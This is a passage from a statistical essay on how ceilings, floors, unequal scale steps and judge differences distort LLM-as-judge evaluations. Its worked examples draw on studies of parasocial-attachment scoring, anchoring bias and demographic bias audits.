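| Weaker answers | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Stronger answers | 4.6 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The gains differ by 0.6 points, although the prompt helped both groups equally. The researcher might conclude that the prompt mainly helps weak answers.

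A ceiling can also hide a real difference. If the prompt had raised the weaker group's quality by 0.4 points and the stronger group's by 1.0, both groups' scores would have risen by only 0.4.

The problem is slightly milder when answers within a group vary in quality. If quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.8 in each group, the average scores rise by 0.96 and 0.45, which still leaves a false difference of about half a point.

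### When a point is not always worth the same

Score gains can also be misleading in the middle of a scale. In the threshold model, the cut points don't have to be evenly spaced, so going from 4 to 5 may take a much larger improvement than going from 3 to 4. *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes* (Yamauchi, 2020) points out that the difference between two ordinal scores, which record only an order, is not well defined.

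Averaging treats every step on the scale as equal, which can reverse a comparison. Suppose system A gets a 4 on all ten answers, while system B gets six 3s and four 5s. A leads 4.0 to 3.8. But if the step from 4 to 5 is worth twice as much as the step from 3 to 4, a 5 should count as 6, and B leads 4.2 to 4.0. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) warn in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that leaderboards routinely assume equal steps and that more data cannot correct the resulting error.

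Researchers can test a result by recomputing it in other units, as *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) does. Accuracy rose from 17% to 62% on easy benchmark items but only from 57% to 66% on real data, so the benchmark gain was about 36 percentage points larger. It was also larger in log-odds and in the share of errors removed, which makes the existence of a gap a solid finding. But the size of the gap depended on the unit. The estimated share of the gain that failed to carry over to real data was 79% in percentage points, 80% in log-odds and 60% in errors removed.

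### A judge that rarely gave a zero

Floors cause the same problem as ceilings, and two judges can have different floors on the same scale. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark that measures whether chatbots encourage parasocial attachment, a one-sided emotional bond that a user forms with a chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4 played four different users in 800 conversations with eight models. In some conversations, the user increasingly treated the chatbot as human, became attached to it, came to depend on it, or did all three. In the control conversations, the user did none of these.

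Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, scored every reply from 0 to 3 on seven signals. A reply that maintains a boundary gets 0, a neutral one gets 1, and one that encourages attachment gets 2 or 3.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Turns scored 0 | 52.4% | 8.9% |
| Average score in control conversations | 0.29 | 1.21 |
| Highest model's average divided by lowest | 7.1 | 2.4 |
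| Significant increases under all three pressures together | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Significant increases under one pressure | 22 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| Decreases under one pressure | 1 of 24 | 8 of 24 |

The judges ranked the eight models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. But in 10 of the 24 tests of a single pressure, they disagreed about whether there was a significant increase, and in 7 of those 10 the effects had opposite signs.

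A judge that never gives the lowest score can shrink an effect. As a simplified example, suppose the Claude judge gives a model's control replies a 0 in 80% of cases and a 1 in 20%, for an average of 0.2. Under pressure, the model's replies get a 0 in 50% of cases, a 1 in 30% and a 2 in 20%, for an average of 0.7. The effect is 0.5 points. If another judge gives a 1 wherever the Claude judge gives a 0, the averages become 1.0 and 1.2, and the effect falls to 0.2. A smaller effect is harder to distinguish from chance, so some results are no longer statistically significant.

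The rubric may have caused the difference, because under it judges give ordinary empathy a 1 instead of a 0 when the user is distressed. Singh and colleagues wrote this rule for the signals of dependency, but they think GPT-5.2 applied it to all seven.

Changing any number of zeros to ones raises the floor but cannot reverse the effect in this example, so something else must have differed between the conditions. With GPT-5.2 as judge, both Claude models in the test scored lower under all three single pressures than in the control conversations. Perhaps a user who asks for help with homework gives the model no reason to set a boundary, so the reply is neutral and gets a 1. When a user declares an attachment, the model may set a boundary and get a 0. The Claude judge's scores could not have shown this improvement if the control replies had already received a 0. In that case, the floor would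 have hidden a real decrease that GPT-5.2's scores correctly showed.

A simpler explanation for the change from 7.1 to 2.4 is that the ratio depends on where zero falls on the scale. A ratio is meaningful only if zero means none of the thing measured. The Claude judge's lowest and highest averages were 0.139 and 0.987. Adding half a point to both would reduce their ratio from 7.1 to 2.3 without changing the gap between them.

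Correlating the judges' overall scores across all 800 conversations also made the judges look more interchangeable than they were. That correlation was 0.80, but the correlation within a single model's conversations was only 0.47 on average. Much of the higher figure comes from large differences between models. The tests for an effect of pressure compared each model with itself, so the lower figure is the relevant one.

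Not every missing effect comes from a floor or ceiling. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no increase in dependency scores, though its control average of 0.50 could have risen by 2.5 points on a scale that ends at 3. Singh and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the scores didn't increase because the control average left little room to rise.

### Equal errors and unequal errors

A yes-or-no judge with the same error rates for every system keeps their order, as we saw earlier, although it shrinks the gaps between them. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) shows how little it takes for unequal errors to reverse an effect. Suppose a new version of a system raises the true share of good answers from 63% to 65%. A judge passes 10% of bad answers from either version and 95% of the old version's good answers, but only 92% of the new version's, perhaps because it dislikes their style. The pass rates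 are

$$\text{old: } 0.63 \times 0.95 + 0.37 \times 0.10 = 63.55\%$$

$$\text{new: } 0.65 \times 0.92 + 0.35 \times 0.10 = 63.30\%$$

A real improvement of 2 points looks like a loss of a quarter of a point because the judge's pass rates for the two versions' good answers differ by three percentage points. If the judge had passed 95% of both versions' good answers, the scores would have shown a gain of 1.7 points.

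A judge's scores for one condition can also exaggerate an effect. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) studied models that make decompiled code (code that software reconstructs from a finished program) easier to read. One human rater gave the raw code an average of 3.00 for usefulness and the improved version 4.25. The judge largely agreed with the rater about the order, with a correlation of 0.77, but the gap between its average scores was 2.8 times as large. Nearly all the disagreement was about the raw code. With one rater and 20 pairs, we can't tell whose scores were closer to the truth.

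### A shift that persisted below the ceiling

A ceiling may also explain an effect that researchers attribute to something else. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether an earlier score influences a judge. Eight judges scored 20 fixed answers from 0 to 5, with and without a note that described the answer as a revision and gave a random previous score, always below 4. Seven judges gave lower scores with the note. The largest average drop was 0.71 points, for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

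Suppose the note only made the judges less consistent. An answer that normally gets 3.5 would sometimes get 3 and sometimes 4, and its average would stay the same. An answer that normally gets 5 could only score lower, so its average would fall even if the judges ignored the previous score.

To check this, Kapetanovic and colleagues looked at 60 of the 160 combinations of judge and answer, those whose average score without the note was at least 3.0 and below 4.5. With the note, scores fell in 50 of them, and the average drop across all 60 was 0.23 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.34). The ceiling therefore can't be the whole explanation.

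The ceiling could still explain part of the drops. Across all 160 combinations, drops were about 0.21 points smaller for each extra point of distance from the ceiling. Adjusting for the judge and the type of task gave an estimate of 0.30, but the interval ran from −0.05 to 0.65. Anchoring, a pull towards the previous score, might produce the same pattern, because the previous scores averaged about 2 and an answer that normally gets 5 has further to fall than one that normally gets 3.5. Using previous scores that were higher than an answer deserved would help separate the explanations, because anchoring should then raise the score, while extra noise near the ceiling should still lower it.

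### Rating and ranking in audits of demographic bias

Asking a judge to rank answers avoids the ends of a rating scale, but ranking and rating can give different results. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, July 2026) tested 14 models on 600 requests for financial help, using names to signal the applicants' race and gender. The table compares three groups with White applicants. Positive numbers mean the models gave the group higher priority.

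| Group | Rating from 1 to 5, one request at a time | Ranking, several requests together |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 points | no clear difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 points | −0.044 positions (interval includes zero) |
| Asian | +0.05 points | −0.067 positions |

Only the results for Asian applicants clearly point in opposite directions, and both effects are tiny. An advantage of 0.05 points would result from one extra point on one request in twenty.

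In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (September 2026), Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage and did not find it. They tested five models, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

The studies' methods differ partly in how they handle ties. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed equal ranks. When applications were identical except for the name, the models tied them every time. They also tied every set that differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as a hobby, so the ties were not specific to race. A tie is the right answer for identical applications, but it means that these comparisons can't reveal a small preference. When the applications also differed in quality, which disguised the purpose of the test, the models never tied them all.

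Lukk asked the models to rank the requests, so a slight preference could affect the result even when the requests were nearly identical. Vohra and Ravikiran reanalyzed Lukk's data and estimated the penalty for Asian applicants at 0.050 positions when the comparison was obvious and 0.075 when it was disguised. If all the obvious comparisons had been ties, the overall penalty would have fallen by about a quarter, from 0.067 to roughly 0.05.

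The ranking tests' limited resolution matters more. In hiring, the main ranking test could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.25 positions, almost four times Lukk's largest effect. Vohra and Ravikiran then collected five times as much data in total, which reduced the smallest detectable difference to 0.074 positions and ruled out a penalty larger than 0.052. But this result is for Black applicants, for whom Lukk had found no ranking penalty. In lending and triage, the smallest detectable differences were 0.13 and 0.23 positions. The audit therefore leaves open whether models slightly penalise Asian applicants when ranking them in these fields.

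Ties and low resolution can hide a small effect, but they don't turn an advantage into a penalty. They may explain why the later audit found no effect, but not why Lukk found opposite signs. The opposite signs could be due to chance, since both intervals for Asian applicants come close to zero. Models may also judge applicants differently when comparing them side by side.

A similar problem arose when Lukk asked the models to divide $10,000. When the requests differed only in the applicants' race, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the requests also described different situations, it split the money equally only 2% of the time, and the average gap between racial groups rose from $36 to $121. An equal split is fair when the requests are otherwise identical, but it is little evidence of how a model treats requests that differ in other ways.

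### Counting the scores at each end

The easiest check is to report how many scores are at the minimum and maximum in each group, before and after the change. In the opening example with varied answers, the share of top scores rises from 31% to 77% in the stronger group and from 1% to 11% in the weaker one. A reader who saw those figures would know not to trust the difference in gains.

Counting the responses at the maximum can also show that a ceiling hardly matters. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested whether personalised AI-generated scenarios changed people's attitudes to policy risks. In one study, the share of people who chose the maximum on a question about spending to reduce risk rose from 3.8% to 10.7%. The estimated effect was 0.49 standard deviations with ordinary regression and 0.53 with a method that allows for the ceiling.

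A low count of scores at the ends of the scale is less reassuring if the judge avoids those scores. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) checked this with answers known to be right or wrong. On a scale from 1 to 5, judges gave correct answers an average of 3.91 and incorrect ones 2.32. When the judges could see the correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. A half-point gain is nearly a third of the gap between the averages in the first case, but less than a sixth in the second.

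### Comparing groups at every cut point

An average can also hide where on the scale a change happened. Comparing the share of answers at or below each score shows where it happened, and doesn't assume that the steps between scores are equal. In *Efficient Inference for Distributional Treatment Effects with Partially Observed Outcomes*, Hirata, Byambadalai and colleagues (2026) give the example of an update that reduces the share of answers with the lowest rating from 20% to 10% while the median stays at 3, so a comparison of medians would miss the improvement.

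One method combines a judge's scores for every answer with human ratings for some of them. It estimates the effect on the human ratings, so the estimate can still be valid if the judge uses a different scale and makes systematic errors. Every answer must have some chance of getting a human rating, and the choice of which answers people rate can't depend on unrecorded signs of quality. The comparison of the two versions also has to be fair, which random assignment ensures.

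Using only one cut point is risky because the effect on the pass rate depends on how many answers score close to that point. In the anchoring study, the note lowered average scores by about the same amount for Qwen2.5-7B (0.23) and Llama-3.2-3B (0.25). But the share of answers scoring at least 4, the pass mark, fell by 8.9 percentage points for Qwen and 3.1 for Llama.

Cut points also don't make gains comparable between groups that start at different levels. This table uses the opening example, in which quality rises by 1.0 in both groups and has a standard deviation of 0.8.

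| Group | At least 4 before | At least 4 after | Gain in percentage points | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker answers | 11% | 50% | 39 | 1.25 |
| Stronger answers | 77% | 98% | 20 | 1.25 |

Going by the percentages, the prompt again appears to have helped the weaker group more. The last column gives the right answer, but calculating it requires a model of the quality behind the scores.

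### Regression for censored and ordinal scores

Censored regression, or the Tobit model, treats a top score as "5 or higher" and estimates how far quality extends beyond the end of the scale. It usually assumes that quality follows a normal distribution with the same spread in every group, and that steps on the scale are equal. It also assumes that quality can exceed the level that earns a top score. If a 5 means that a program passes every test, the ceiling hides no differences, because a program can't be more correct than that.

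The method also needs some scores below the ceiling. In the first example, every answer in the stronger group scores exactly 5.0, so no regression can distinguish a quality increase of 0.4 from one of 4.

Ordinal regression estimates the cut points from the data instead of assuming equal steps. It works like the calculation in the last column of the table above. If 11% of a group's answers reach a cut point, a normal distribution places the group's average 1.25 standard deviations below it. If that share rises to 50%, the average has risen to the cut point, a gain of 1.25 standard deviations. The stronger group's average moves from 0.75 to 2.0 standard deviations above the cut point, which is the same gain.

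This depends on the groups having the same spread. If the stronger group's standard deviation were 0.4 instead of 0.8, a gain of 1.0 would be 2.5 standard deviations, and the regression would show a false difference in the opposite direction. Ordinal scores contain little information about the size of the hidden unit. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) found a similar limit when estimating whether judges and reference raters make related errors. Adding more raters with ordinal scores did not help, but using three or more references with finely graded scores did.

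Economists have adapted difference-in-differences to ordinal data. Yamauchi's method estimates the effect at every cut point, and *Difference-in-differences with ordinal data* (Hole and Ratcliffe, 2025) offers an estimator designed to be easy to use. For scores that can't be negative and are often zero, *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios* (Lee and Lee, 2025) recommends a type of Poisson regression, which compares proportional changes. This would be a poor fit for CoMPASS, because proportional changes depend on what counts as zero, and its judges disagreed about that.

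### Repeating the test with another judge

Repeating the whole analysis with a different judge can expose a problem like the one in CoMPASS, and it requires no model of hidden quality. But it works only if the judges use the scale differently. Two judges that both give nearly every strong answer a 5 would produce the same false difference as in the opening example.

The evaluator also has to choose the main judge and the tests in advance, because they could otherwise report whichever judge gives the more striking result. Singh and colleagues report all their tests under both judges, treat the order of the models as their firm result and describe the effect sizes as specific to the Claude judge. To find out which judge's effect sizes are closer to the truth, human raters would need to score a sample of replies from both the control and the pressured conversations. They would need both kinds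 to see whether a judge's errors change when the user applies pressure.
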